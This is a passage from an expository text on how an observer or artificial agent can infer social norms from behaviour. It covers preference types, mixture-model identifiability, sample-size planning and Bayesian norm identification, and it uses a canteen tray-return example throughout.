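Only the first of these closely matches one of the canteen's types. An efficiency-sensitive person takes a large bonus when the other player has few points to lose, but forgoes a small one when the other player has many. If the learner doesn't record what is at stake, this behavior will look like carelessness. In the canteen, such a diner might return her tray at lunchtime, when others need the table, but leave it there mid-afternoon.

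### People who comply when others do

Some people follow a norm only as long as enough others do. Economists call them *conditional cooperators*. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) looked for them with a public goods game. Each player had to say how much they would put into the common pot for each average contribution by the others, from nothing up to the maximum. Some players would have contributed nothing whatever the others gave, since keeping the money always paid more. Many others offered more when the rest gave more, and later experiments have found the same pattern.

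The questions about other people's contributions are essential because an observer can't tell from a single contribution whether a player would have contributed regardless of what others did. Similarly, Fehr and colleagues could not have found conditional cooperators in their Swiss data, because participants chose without seeing what anyone else did.

The student experiment came closer to finding conditional cooperators. Strong altruists who were ahead would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar, and $1.59 if that person had just made a kind move. Moderate altruists didn't respond to kindness. But the strong altruists were responding to how one person treated them, while a conditional cooperator responds to how a group behaves.

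Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, gave participants strong incentives to break a rule and found that examples of violations led to further violations. Lugrin and colleagues also showed participants groups that followed or approved of the norm to different degrees. Their four types reacted in fundamentally different ways, so a modeller shouldn't assume that everyone's compliance depends equally on what others do or approve of.

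A conditional diner needs her own likelihood. One option is to multiply w by the share of other people's trays that go back to the rack. With a w of 3 and a far rack, leaving her tray behind scores −3 times that share, and returning it still scores −1. She therefore prefers to return her tray if more than a third of the other trays go back.

Suppose that 25% of diners are compliant, 45% conditional and 30% selfish, with the same trembles as before. If the conditional diners return their trays, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which is above a third, so they keep returning them. If they leave their trays, the rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, which is below a third, so they keep leaving them. The same people with the same norm can therefore settle at either rate. Both rates are close to the averages for Singapore's hawker centres in 2020 and 2021, but the calculation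 is not evidence that this happened there.

A model without conditional diners would have to count them as compliant in the tidy canteen and selfish in the messy one.

### Types or points on a scale

All these types may be convenient divisions of a continuum. Regard for other people may vary as smoothly as height does, and a model that allows for only three types will sort people into three groups even if there are no distinct types.

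The student data don't necessarily count against this, even though nearly every student belonged to one type with a probability close to 1. The model had 117 choices from each student, and with that much data the best-fitting type can have a probability close to 1 even if no type fits well. Suppose a canteen model has two equally common types, one that returns 90% of trays and one that returns 50%. A diner who returns 70 of 100 trays is exactly halfway between them, but her record is about 1,260 times more likely under the 50% type, so the model assigns her to it with a probability above 99.9%.

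Fehr and colleagues have better evidence. Before applying any clustering method, they plotted each person's most frequent choice when helping was possible against their most frequent choice when harming was possible. People's choices gathered at three points, which matched the three groups. This doesn't prove that their motives fall into three kinds, because people who care about equality to different degrees may all pick the equal split. That uncertainty matters less to a learner that only needs to predict what people do.

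If people differed in important ways within each type, a model fitted to each individual should predict new choices much better than a three-type model. The gain was small or absent in both studies. On new divisions of money, the three-type model of Fehr and colleagues predicted 66.5–72.5% of choices exactly, depending on the data set, and the individual model predicted 67.9–70.4%.

Bruhin and colleagues used their estimates to predict which students would repay another person's trust. Type membership, together with personality and background, explained 34.9% of the variation in their choices. Adding the individual estimates raised this to 37.4%, so there were some real differences within types. But individual estimates also reflect a person's random mistakes, which the type estimates average out. The students' estimated weights for other people's money clustered around the three types, but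 their responses to kindness and unkindness did not. Types may therefore summarize some motives well and others poorly.

People also change type. After three months, 76% of the students were still the same type, compared with about 41% if their types in May had been unrelated to those in February. The moderate altruists were the most stable, at 84%, followed by the strong altruists at 74%, while only 9 of the 19 behindness-averse students kept their type. In the Swiss survey, the selfish group grew from 46 to 75 of the same 467 people over three years, so at least 29 people moved into it, though the three groups stayed recognizable.

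### Borrowing the shares for a canteen

The canteen's invented shares look reasonable beside these results. The share of compliant diners, 60%, is within the 55–70% of people who obey arbitrary rules, and the share of careless diners, 10%, is close to the 8% of students whose choices made little sense. The share of selfish diners, 30%, is higher than Fehr and colleagues found, but lower than in the studies that defined a selfish type in advance. These results also suggest giving some compliant diners a small w and adding a conditional type.

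These shares come from different games, so a modeller should give them only a little weight, for example by treating them as a small number of imaginary diners. A prior worth ten diners would consist of six compliant, three selfish and one careless. If the newcomer then meets 40 real diners and can tell that 12 of them are compliant, the estimated compliant share is (6 + 12) / (10 + 40), or 36%. With the same proportions but a prior worth 1,000 diners, the estimate would be 59%, barely below the 60% the newcomer started with.

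People's behaviour in one game carries over to others to some extent. In *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues measured how a large and varied sample of Danes valued other people's payoffs. These valuations predicted their behaviour in a public goods game and a trust game better than any of 21 other characteristics. But the behindness-averse students in Zurich often repaid trust when doing so cost them little, although the estimates implied that they never would. Bruhin and colleagues suspect the reason is that an act of trust is more obviously kind than the moves in their main experiment.

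A canteen differs from the laboratory in more ways than one laboratory game differs from another. Diners can see each other, eat there repeatedly and may not know the rule, and complying requires a walk rather than money. The experiments give a modeller good reason to include people who comply only when it takes little sacrifice or only when they are in company, but the modeller has to watch the diners in a particular canteen to estimate how many such people there are.

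## How many people and how many episodes are needed

The newcomer can gather more evidence by watching more diners, watching each diner at more meals, or choosing meals at which the types would act differently. More diners make the estimated type shares more precise and raise the chance of meeting a rare type. More meals per diner show how consistent each person is, which helps the newcomer work out what types exist and who belongs to which. Neither helps if the types act alike at those meals. To tell compliant diners from selfish ones, the newcomer needs to see meals at which following the norm takes effort, which in the canteen are those eaten far from the rack.

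The amount of data needed also depends on the question. A newcomer who already knows how each type behaves, and only wants to know whether there is a return norm, has to distinguish a return rate of 62% from one of 14%. Observing one costly meal from each of ten diners is usually enough. Finding out which types exist and how common each one is takes far more data.

### One or two meals per diner

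One costly meal per diner gives the newcomer only an overall return rate, which different mixes of diners can produce. The three-type canteen's 62% could also come from 65% compliant and 35% selfish diners:

0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62.

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, apart from which type gets which name. Blischke (1962), in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, points out that a mixture can be estimated only if it is identifiable. With one costly meal per diner, the overall rate is identifiable but the type shares are not. Adding more diners improves the estimate of the overall rate but cannot make the type shares identifiable.

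A second costly meal with the same diners separates the two mixes slightly.

| Trays returned out of two | Compliant, selfish and careless (60/30/10) | Compliant and selfish (65/35) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.514 | 0.530 |
| One | 0.212 | 0.180 |
| Neither | 0.274 | 0.290 |

If the newcomer compares only the share of diners who return both trays, the difference of 0.016 should be at least two standard errors. A standard error is the typical chance variation in a sample's share, which is about 0.5/√n for n diners, so the newcomer needs about 3,900 diners. The share who return exactly one tray is more useful because careless diners do this so often. It differs by 0.032 and varies less from sample to sample, so about 650 diners are enough.

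Watching each diner over more meals further reduces the number of diners needed. Over five costly meals, 13.5% of diners in the three-type canteen return two or three trays, compared with 8.1% in the two-type canteen. About 160 diners are enough to detect that difference, so the newcomer watches 800 meals in total instead of 1,300.

### Why three types need five episodes

These calculations assume that the newcomer knows how often each type returns its trays. If the newcomer has to estimate those rates too, two meals per diner are too few, however many diners there are. The three canteens below give identical results over two meals at which returning a tray is inconvenient, and differ only at the third.

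| Types and their return rates | Chance of returning two out of two | Chance of returning three out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% at 0.9, 30% at 0.1, 10% at 0.5 | 0.514 | 0.450 |
| 64% at 0.89, 36% at 0.14 | 0.514 | 0.452 |
| 50% at 0.98, 50% at 0.26 | 0.514 | 0.479 |

*Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that m yes/no observations per person determine only the first m moments of the distribution of rates, meaning the average rate, the average squared rate and so on. All three canteens have an average rate of 0.62 and an average squared rate of 0.514, so two observations per person cannot distinguish them.

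In general, a mixture of K types with unknown yes/no rates needs at least 2K − 1 episodes per person. After N meals, a diner has returned between 0 and N trays. The probabilities of these N + 1 outcomes sum to one, so the data provide N independent numbers. The model has K unknown rates and K − 1 unknown shares, because the shares also sum to one, so N must be at least 2K − 1. This means three meals for two types and five for three types.

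Counting shows only that fewer than 2K − 1 episodes are too few. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits Henry Teicher with proving that 2K − 1 are enough. Teicher's *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (1963) gives further results for mixtures of finitely many yes/no rates. The 2K − 1 rule assumes that the types have different rates, that each diner keeps one type, and that meals are independent once the type is known.

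*Mixtures of Experts Models* also illustrates the rule with two simulated data sets of 500 observations, each drawn from two types whose true rates were 0.27 and 0.82. One data set had two observations from each of 250 people, and the other had five from each of 100. The estimates clustered around the true rates when each person had five observations, but when each had only two, they spread along a curve of very different pairs of rates that fitted the data about equally well.

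Observing too few meals can also hide a type. Over three meals when returning a tray is inconvenient, a canteen where about 65% of diners return 88% of their trays and the other 35% return 13% gives the same results as the three-type canteen. A newcomer who stopped at three meals could fit two types perfectly and not notice that one diner in ten is careless.

The newcomer needs fewer meals if the rates are known, because only two shares are then unknown. Two meals per diner at the less convenient rack are enough, as is one meal at each rack. The return rate at the rack by the exit is 0.9 minus 0.4 times the careless share, so a rate of 86% means that 10% of diners are careless. But this estimate is sensitive to the assumed rates. If compliant and selfish diners return 88% of trays there instead of 90%, the same 86% implies that only 5% are careless.

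Recording more than yes or no also helps. Suppose the newcomer notes whether a diner takes the tray to the rack, leaves it, or dumps it on somebody else's table. According to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022), three meals per diner are enough to identify a mixture of three types, provided no type's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

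A modeller who doesn't want to fix the number of types can estimate the whole distribution of return rates. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that this can work even when there is too little data on each person to estimate that person's rate. But *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the number of observations per person, t, is small compared with the logarithm of the number of people, the best achievable error is of order 1/t, and adding more people hardly reduces it. The error is the average amount by which people's estimated rates would have to shift to match the true distribution.

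### Classifying one diner

Working out which type a particular diner belongs to is a different calculation. At the far rack, a returned tray multiplies the odds that a diner is compliant rather than selfish by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and an abandoned tray divides them by 9. A compliant diner returns nine trays in ten, so each meal adds an average of

0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76

to the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 99 to 1 have a logarithm of 4.60. Starting from even odds, it takes 4.60 / 1.76 = 2.6 costly meals to get there, or some three in practice.

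If the two types returned 70% and 50% of their trays instead, a returned tray would multiply the odds by only 1.4 and an abandoned one by 0.6. The average gain would be 0.082 per meal, and the newcomer would need about 56 meals.

These are averages, and some diners' behavior will mislead the newcomer for longer. If the newcomer assigns each diner to the more likely type after three costly meals, they will misclassify about 2.8% of compliant and selfish diners. With rates of 70% and 50%, they will still misclassify about 6% after 56 meals.

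The same calculation gives the number of meals needed to reach 99 to 1 for each pair of types in the canteen.

| Types to tell apart | Rack far away | Rack by the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant and selfish | 3 | No number is enough |
| Compliant and careless | 13 | 13 |
| Selfish and careless | 13 | 13 |

Compliant and selfish diners act alike at the rack by the exit. If only one meal in four is far from the rack, the average gain per meal therefore falls from 1.76 to 0.44, and the newcomer has to watch ten or eleven meals instead of three.

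Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, prove a general version of this for sequences of states. They use the same average gain, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and weight each situation by how often it occurs, so a situation contributes little if it is rare or if the types behave similarly in it. To classify every sequence correctly, the sequence length times this weighted divergence must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sequences.

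Keeping the total number of mistakes the same in a larger group takes slightly longer records of each person. With 100 compliant and selfish diners, five costly meals per diner lead to about one misclassification in total. With 1,000 diners, it takes about nine meals per diner to keep the total at one.

### Different situations and changing types

The 2K − 1 rule applies to repeated meals at the same rack. The newcomer could also watch each diner in several situations, such as when the rack is far away, when it is full, or when nobody else is at the table. Each type can then have a separate return rate in each situation.

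*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) shows that K types are then generically identifiable from 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 yes/no situations, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. "Generically" means for all but a vanishingly small part of the possible parameter settings. Three types need five situations, as under the 2K − 1 rule, but eight types need only seven instead of 15. The result assumes that the number of types is known and that a diner's choices are independent given the diner's type.

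Their proof groups the situations into three bundles and applies a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. For three types and five situations, it goes as follows:

1. Put two situations in one bundle, two in another and one in the last. The bundles have four, four and two possible outcomes.
2. For each bundle, take the number of outcomes or the number of types, whichever is smaller. This gives 3, 3 and 2.
3. Add them up. Kruskal's condition requires a total of at least 2K + 2, which is 8 for three types, and 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

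With four situations the best total is 7, so the theorem does not apply. Allman and colleagues report that Leo Goodman had found that the model with three types and four yes/no situations is not identifiable. Counting parameters would not reveal this, because the model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 independent numbers.

The exceptions matter in the canteen. They include two types with the same rate in every situation, and repeated meals at the same rack, where each type's rate is the same every time. The newcomer therefore cannot use the smaller number for repeated meals. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) shows that there are no exceptions if all K types have different rates in each of 2K − 1 situations. A rack by the exit would not count towards this total.

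Repeated meals can also be combined with varied situations. The condition in *Modeling Missing at Random Neuropsychological Test Scores* (2023) implies that two meals in each of three situations are generically enough for three types.

If a diner's type can change between meals, we need a record of consecutive meals. For a Markov chain with K types, Allman and colleagues show that 2K − 1 consecutive yes/no observations are enough to identify the model for almost all parameter values, so five meals would do for three types. One exception is a diner who draws a new type at every meal regardless of the previous one. Her meals are independent of each other, so even a lifetime of meals with the same inconvenient rack would show only that she returns 62% of her trays.

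### Longer sequences of behaviour

A robot that follows diners from the queue to the exit records many steps per visit. The theory for such data concerns sequential behaviour in general, not norms. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) studies unlabelled trajectories from K different Markov chains or Markov decision processes (models in which the next state depends on the current state and the chosen action).

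Their method estimates from each trajectory how likely each next state is, compares trajectories in pairs, groups the similar ones, and fits a model to each group. They prove that it can label every trajectory correctly, with high probability, given about

- K²S trajectories, where S is the number of states, and
- a length of about K^1.5 times the mixing time for each trajectory, where the mixing time is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting point to stop mattering.

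These figures omit logarithmic terms and constants that depend on the models. Going from two types to three multiplies the required number of trajectories by 2.25 and their required length by about 1.8.

The theorem assumes that every process settles into a stable long-run pattern. It also assumes that, for each pair of processes, there is some combination of state and action that both visit often enough and for which the probabilities of the next state differ clearly between the two.

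The second assumption is a problem for norm learning. Diners in one canteen share the same environment, so a compliant diner and a selfish diner who both walk towards the rack will both arrive there. They differ in how often they choose to walk, and the theorem for decision processes does not use differences in choices. A modeller can avoid this problem by recording only states, not actions. The step from "finished eating" to "at the rack" then has a probability of 0.9 for one type and 0.1 for the other, and the theorem for Markov chains applies.

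Kausik and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 trajectories from two simulated grids. The agent chose its actions the same way in both, but one grid tended to push it towards worse squares. Clustering improved sharply once trajectories reached 60 to 70 steps, nearly three times the mixing time. The full method labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for expectation-maximization with random starting values.

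Very short trajectories are far less efficient. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) cites a method that needed 100 million trajectories of length three to get the classification error below 10%. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) prove a similar identifiability result for types that differ in both reward and temperature, provided the trajectories are long enough.

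### Rare types

The number of diners needed usually depends on the rarest type the newcomer cares about. If 10% of diners are careless, the newcomer needs 29 diners for a 95% chance of meeting at least one careless diner, or 299 if only 1% are careless.

Meeting one careless diner is not enough to learn how careless diners behave. To estimate their return rate to within 10 percentage points, at two standard errors, the newcomer needs to see about 100 meals by careless diners, for example ten meals from each of ten diners. If 10% of diners are careless, the newcomer has to watch about 100 diners to find those ten, and if 1% are, about 1,000. Even these numbers assume that the newcomer can recognize careless diners perfectly.

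In the theorem of Kausik and colleagues, the number of trajectories that is enough for the guarantee grows with the inverse square of the rarest type's share, so halving that share quadruples the number. They describe this dependence as conservative, and the number needed in practice may grow more slowly.

The rare type may be the compliant one. In a canteen where only 5% of diners follow the norm, a newcomer who watches 20 diners has a 36% chance of seeing no compliant diner, and watching the same 20 people for longer would not reduce that chance.

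### Meals that resemble each other

A diner with a deadline may leave her tray behind every day for a week, and the newcomer learns little more from watching five of her meals that week than from watching one. The formulas above assume that a diner's meals are independent once her type is known, so they would count the five meals as five separate pieces of evidence that she is selfish.

The standard correction divides the number of episodes by a design effect. If any two of a diner's N meals have a correlation of ρ within her type, they are worth

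N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

independent meals. With a correlation of 0.5, five meals are worth 1.7, and no number of meals is ever worth more than two. The newcomer would do better to spread the meals over several months.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, show how inaccurate estimates can be when a model ignores the dependence between repeated judgements. Their data are language models' yes/no judgements about whether an answer is correct, but the statistical problem is the same because each set of judgements depends on a hidden class. They had seven models judge each item ten times. On one of their two sets of items, the ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A mixture model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings they tested.

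Estimating the correlation requires more episodes. Zhang and Martinez prove that, for two classes, it raises the number of judgements needed per item from three to five, because two different sets of parameters can fit four judgements per item equally well. Their proof does not cover three types, but five meals per diner would presumably be too few if the correlation is also unknown.

### Planning the data collection

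Suppose the newcomer expects the three types of canteen diner but doesn't know their return rates, and wants to see about 20 careless diners. The newcomer could plan as follows.

1. **Choose the situations.** For each pair of types, write down the expected return rates in every available situation, and check that at least one situation separates them. Far racks separate all three pairs.
2. **Set the number of costly meals per diner.** Three types with unknown rates need at least five. A newcomer who also wants to classify individual diners should plan for about 13, the number needed to tell compliant diners from careless ones.
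3. **Allow for correlation.** If meals have a correlation of 0.1 within a type, nine costly meals are worth five independent ones.
4. **Convert costly meals into ordinary ones.** If half of all meals are far from the rack, the newcomer has to follow each diner for about 18 meals. The other nine still help to identify careless diners.
5. **Set the number of diners.** With an expected careless share of 10%, 20 careless diners require about 200 diners. This number also limits the precision of the shares. Even if the newcomer classified everybody correctly, the estimated compliant share would have a margin of about seven percentage points either way, and halving that margin would take 800 diners.
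6. **Make sure of who is who.** If the newcomer mistakes a compliant diner and a selfish diner for the same person, their combined record looks careless.
7. **Simulate the plan.** Generate artificial data of the planned size from the three types, and again from a rival mix such as 65% compliant and 35% selfish, then fit the model to both. If the estimates are right on average but vary widely from one simulated data set to the next, add diners. If very different mixes fit the same data equally well, add meals per diner or new situations.
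8. **Start with a pilot.** Watch a few dozen diners first, and replace the guesses about shares, rates and correlation with estimates from the pilot before deciding how long to continue.

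## Bayesian updating over a list of candidate norms

A newcomer who can list every norm the canteen might have can update the probability of each one after each episode. This requires knowing how probable the episode would be under every candidate norm. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) presents such a method for artificial agents entering a society whose members sometimes follow the norms and sometimes break them.

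### Writing out the candidates

In their model, agents move around a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is a situation, each link is an action, and a plan is a path from a starting point to a goal. The canteen can be drawn as a graph whose points are the counter, the tables, the rack, the kitchen and the exit. Norms restrict the path. Candidate norms take three forms, each of which can require or forbid something.

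| When the norm applies | Requirement | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Visit the rack at some point | Never enter the kitchen |
| At the next step after a given point | From the table, go straight to the rack | From the table, don't go straight to the exit |
| At any time after a given point | After sitting at a table, visit the rack before leaving | After visiting the rack, don't return to the counter |

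The list contains every norm of these forms that fits the graph, and it grows quickly with the size of the graph. A graph with 35 points has 70 unconditional candidates, about 2,400 that apply at any time after a given point, and two more for every link.

Some candidates amount to the same thing. If the only routes from the table to the exit go past the rack or past the drinks machine, forbidding the drinks machine is equivalent to requiring the rack. Several norms can also hold at once, so the probabilities of the candidates need not sum to one, and the learner can't simply rescale them as Bayes' rule normally requires. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this by comparing each candidate separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms:

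new odds = old odds × P(episode | candidate norm) / P(episode | no norm)

Odds of 3 mean that the candidate is three times as probable as there being no norm.

### A hidden decision in every episode

To calculate these probabilities, the learner needs a model of how agents choose. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, an agent with a goal does the following:

1. It lists all the plans that would reach the goal.
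2. It decides whether to comply with the norm this time.
3. If it decides to comply, it removes the plans that violate the norm and picks one of the rest at random.
4. Otherwise, it picks at random from all the plans.

The learner never sees the decision in step 2. This is a latent type that lasts for one episode, like that of a diner who draws a new type at every meal. An agent that decides not to comply ignores the norm rather than setting out to break it, so it may still pick a plan that respects the norm by chance. If c is the compliance rate, the probability of a plan is

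P(plan | norm) = c × P(plan | choice among norm-respecting plans) + (1 − c) × P(plan | choice among all plans).

If every plan that reaches the goal breaks the norm, the learner sets the first term to zero, on the assumption that a compliant agent would have given up that goal.

Suppose that another canteen has its rack in the middle of the room. A diner can take ten equally likely routes from the table to the exit, and four of them bypass the rack. The candidate norm is that diners must stop at the rack, and the learner assumes a compliance rate of 0.9. If the norm exists, the probability of a particular route that respects it is

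0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.16.

A particular route that respects the norm has a probability of 0.16 if the norm exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, so seeing it multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.6. A particular route that bypasses the rack has a probability of 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01 with the norm and 0.1 without it, so it multiplies the odds by 0.1. Since 1.6 to the fifth power is about 10, five respectful routes roughly offset one violation.

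Over many episodes, the odds in favour of the norm rise if fewer than about 17% of routes bypass the rack. If the norm exists and the assumed compliance rate is right, only 4% of routes will bypass it, because even diners who ignore the norm stop at the rack 60% of the time. Starting from odds of 0.5, the learner would need about 15 episodes on average to reach 99 to 1 in favour of a norm that exists, and about six to reach 99 to 1 against one that doesn't.

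Respectful behaviour is stronger evidence when the norm rules out more of the alternatives. If only one route in ten bypassed the rack, a respectful route would multiply the odds by 1.1, and 24 such routes would offset one violation. If nine routes bypassed the rack, the one respectful route would multiply the odds by 9.1.

The routes also needn't be equally likely. In the original canteen, diners return 62% of trays to the far rack if there is a norm and 14% if there isn't, because the walk puts them off. One returned tray multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.62/0.14 = 4.4, and one abandoned tray multiplies them by 0.38/0.86 = 0.44. At the rack by the exit, where the return rate is the same with or without a norm, both factors are 1. Cranefield and colleagues used equal weights in their experiments, but they expect the learner would identify norms faster if plans were weighted by the effort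 they take.

Their method assumes that the learner knows which plans are available and what goal each agent has. That is reasonable for routes across a room, but much less so for international politics, the subject of *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020). When nobody can list the plans, a modeller can fit a statistical model that predicts each event from earlier ones, and use its predictions as the probabilities under "no norm". But if people were already following a norm in the data, the fitted model will have learned part of it, and the comparison will understate the evidence for that norm.

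### Keeping track of who did what

The method assumes that agents decide afresh each time, so it treats ten episodes from one diner the same as ten episodes from ten diners. Suppose one diner stops at the rack five times out of five and another bypasses it five times out of five. Under this assumption, the odds change by a factor of 1.6⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.0001, and the learner almost entirely rejects the norm.

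If instead 90% of diners always comply and 10% never do, the learner should calculate each diner's record as a whole. The first diner's record multiplies the odds by

0.9 × (10/6)⁵ + 0.1 = 11.7,

and the second diner's multiplies them by 0.1. Together they raise the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.17. With permanent types, five violations by the same person mostly show that this person doesn't comply, which the learner needs to establish only once.

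### Evidence from sanctions

Cranefield and colleagues give people's reactions to violations a separate likelihood. It depends on three probabilities: that somebody notices a violation, that somebody who notices it sanctions it, and that an agent is punished for an unrelated reason, such as malice. The learner can't tell a sanction from an unrelated punishment, and isn't told which norm a sanction is for.

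In the experiments, the first two probabilities were 0.99 and the third was 0.01. A step that violates the candidate norm then draws a punishment with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98

if the norm exists, compared with 0.01 if there is no norm. A punished violation therefore multiplies the odds by 98, and an unpunished one by about 0.02. Punishment at a step that doesn't violate the candidate leaves its odds unchanged, because only an unrelated punishment could explain it under either hypothesis.

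The learner multiplies the factor for the reaction by the factor for the route. In the ten-route canteen, a diner who bypasses the rack and gets told off multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.1 × 98 = 9.8, so the violation becomes evidence for the norm. If nobody reacts, the factor is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the learner must see about 13 respectful routes before the odds return to where they were. A reprimand also raises the odds of every other candidate norm that the diner violated at the same step, such as a rule against using that exit, so the learner needs further episodes to tell them apart.

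Few canteens enforce their norms so reliably. If others notice half of all violations and object to one in ten of those they notice, a reprimand multiplies the odds that the norm exists by only about 6, which doesn't quite offset the violation's evidence against it. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.95. A learner that assumed near-certain enforcement in such a canteen would treat polite silence after a violation as strong evidence that there was no norm.

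With the experimental settings above, two unpunished violations reduce a candidate's odds by a factor of about 2,500. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, however, 173 unpunished violations did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's belief. Most human participants in the benchmark said they relied on watching others, either mainly or together with their own violations. Li and colleagues also trained a small model to pick the true norm from a list of candidates, the task in this section, but its success rate in communities with new norms rose only from 0% to 3.9%. Training it to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions worked better, but the success rate reached only 13.7%.

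### Comparison with earlier methods

Cranefield and colleagues compared their learner with learning from sanctions and with the method in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, which learns from compliant agents as follows:

1. Start with every possible obligation on the list.
2. Watch an episode and work out the agent's goal and plan.
3. Cross out every obligation that the agent could have met in this situation but didn't.
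4. Use a planner to find other ways of reaching the same goal. Anything that appears in those plans but not in the agent's own is a possible prohibition.
5. Cross out any prohibition on something that an agent has done.

A single abandoned tray permanently rules out the obligation to return trays. The paper therefore adds a version that counts the episodes for and against each candidate, and accepts the candidate if the ratio of the two exceeds a threshold. The ratio is 62/38, or 1.6, in the canteen with a 62% return rate, and 0.43 in a hawker centre where diners return 30% of trays. With a threshold of 1, the method would find a norm in the canteen but not in the hawker centre, and it provides no way to tell whether 1 is the right threshold. The ratio also does not account for what people would do without a norm. The paper acknowledges that some of the obligations the method finds may be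 mere conventions, or steps with no alternative.

The experiments used a random graph with 35 points and seven norms. Cranefield and colleagues repeated each run 50 times and measured how well the learner could behave, rather than whether it had found the exact norms. Precision is the share of the learner's own plans that respect the real norms. Recall is the share of norm-respecting plans that the learner considers permissible. The results after 20 observations follow.

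| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian learner: precision / recall | Learning from sanctions: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian learner did best at every violation rate, but its precision stayed near 60%, so it would still break a norm in about four plans out of ten. More observations helped little. When agents ignored the norms 1% of the time, precision rose only from 63% after one observation to 65% after 20. Recall rose from 43% to 96%, so the learner mainly stopped avoiding things that were allowed.

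All the runs in this comparison included sanctions, because one of the earlier methods needs them. This helps explain the results in the bottom row, where nobody tries to comply. The routes there carry no information about the norms, so whatever the learner gets right must come from the sanctions. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the learner would do in a canteen where people break the norm and nobody objects. In a separate test with 30% violations, sanctions raised precision but lowered recall.

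The zeros for plan recognition also have little to do with violations. The method scored zero even when agents complied 99% of the time, the kind of behavior it was designed for. It inferred about 27 norms, which together ruled out every plan that respected the real ones. Cranefield and colleagues note that they wrote the real norms in their own method's language, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage.

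### Shared norms and individual desires

So far we have assumed that every diner who ignores the norm chooses in the same way. Real diners want different things. The learner can account for this because a norm applies to everyone, while each diner has their own desires.

Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that diners have a norm of returning trays, and that one diner in five likes returning them. Each diner has a 90% chance of returning her tray if there is a norm or if she likes doing it, and a 10% chance otherwise. After one diner returns her tray, the probability of a norm rises from 50% to 78%, and the probability that she likes returning trays rises from 20% to 31%. If four other diners then return theirs, the probability of a norm exceeds 99%, and the probability that the first diner likes returning trays falls back to about 20%, because the norm is enough to explain what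 she did.

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason this way. Some participants estimated how likely a norm was, how likely people were to want to return a tray, and how likely they were to return it in each case. Tan and Ong combined these estimates using Bayes' rule and compared the results with what other participants concluded after seeing someone act.

The model has three versions. In the first, norms influence both desires and actions. In the second, they influence actions but not desires. In the third, they influence actions only by changing desires. Participants' estimates fit the first version best. Participants thought a norm would make people more likely to want to return a tray, and would make even someone who didn't want to return it more likely to do so.

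The comparison with participants' conclusions was less clear. Averaged over the tray and littering scenarios, the three versions had correlations of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.91, but the first did worst for trays alone. Tan and Ong suspect that participants' assumptions differed too much for the tray data to separate the models. Each scenario also had only one person who could comply and one onlooker, so the experiment didn't test how people combine evidence from a room of diners.

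### A learner that expects everyone to comply

The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* also assumes that agents share norms and pursue their own interests. But it assumes that everyone else knows the norms and tries to comply, with no separate type for agents that ignore them. It attributes violations to randomness in agents' choices.

The learner starts with 68 candidate norms, gives each a probability of 5%, and follows those that reach 95%. Evidence has to multiply a norm's odds by 361 to raise its probability from 5% to 95%. In the ten-route canteen, that would take about 13 routes in a row that respect the norm. The learner picked up most of the simulation's norms in 300 steps, while methods that learn by trial and error, without a model of how others plan, can take millions.

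The learner failed most clearly on the norm that farmers must pay the agents who clean the river. A farmer had to catch up with a cleaner to pay, so payments often didn't happen. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm had risen from 5% to 40%, but it needed 95% to act on the norm. The likelihood didn't account for agents that try to comply and fail, so missed payments counted as evidence against the norm.

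It also accepted many norms that nobody held. With five real norms, it found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. With one real norm, only 6% of the accepted norms were real. Some of these errors came from situations that agents avoided for other reasons. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely got very dirty, and the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was very dirty. In a canteen, a similar learner might conclude that diners must not put trays on the windowsill, when in fact nobody can reach it.

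### Starting probabilities for the norms

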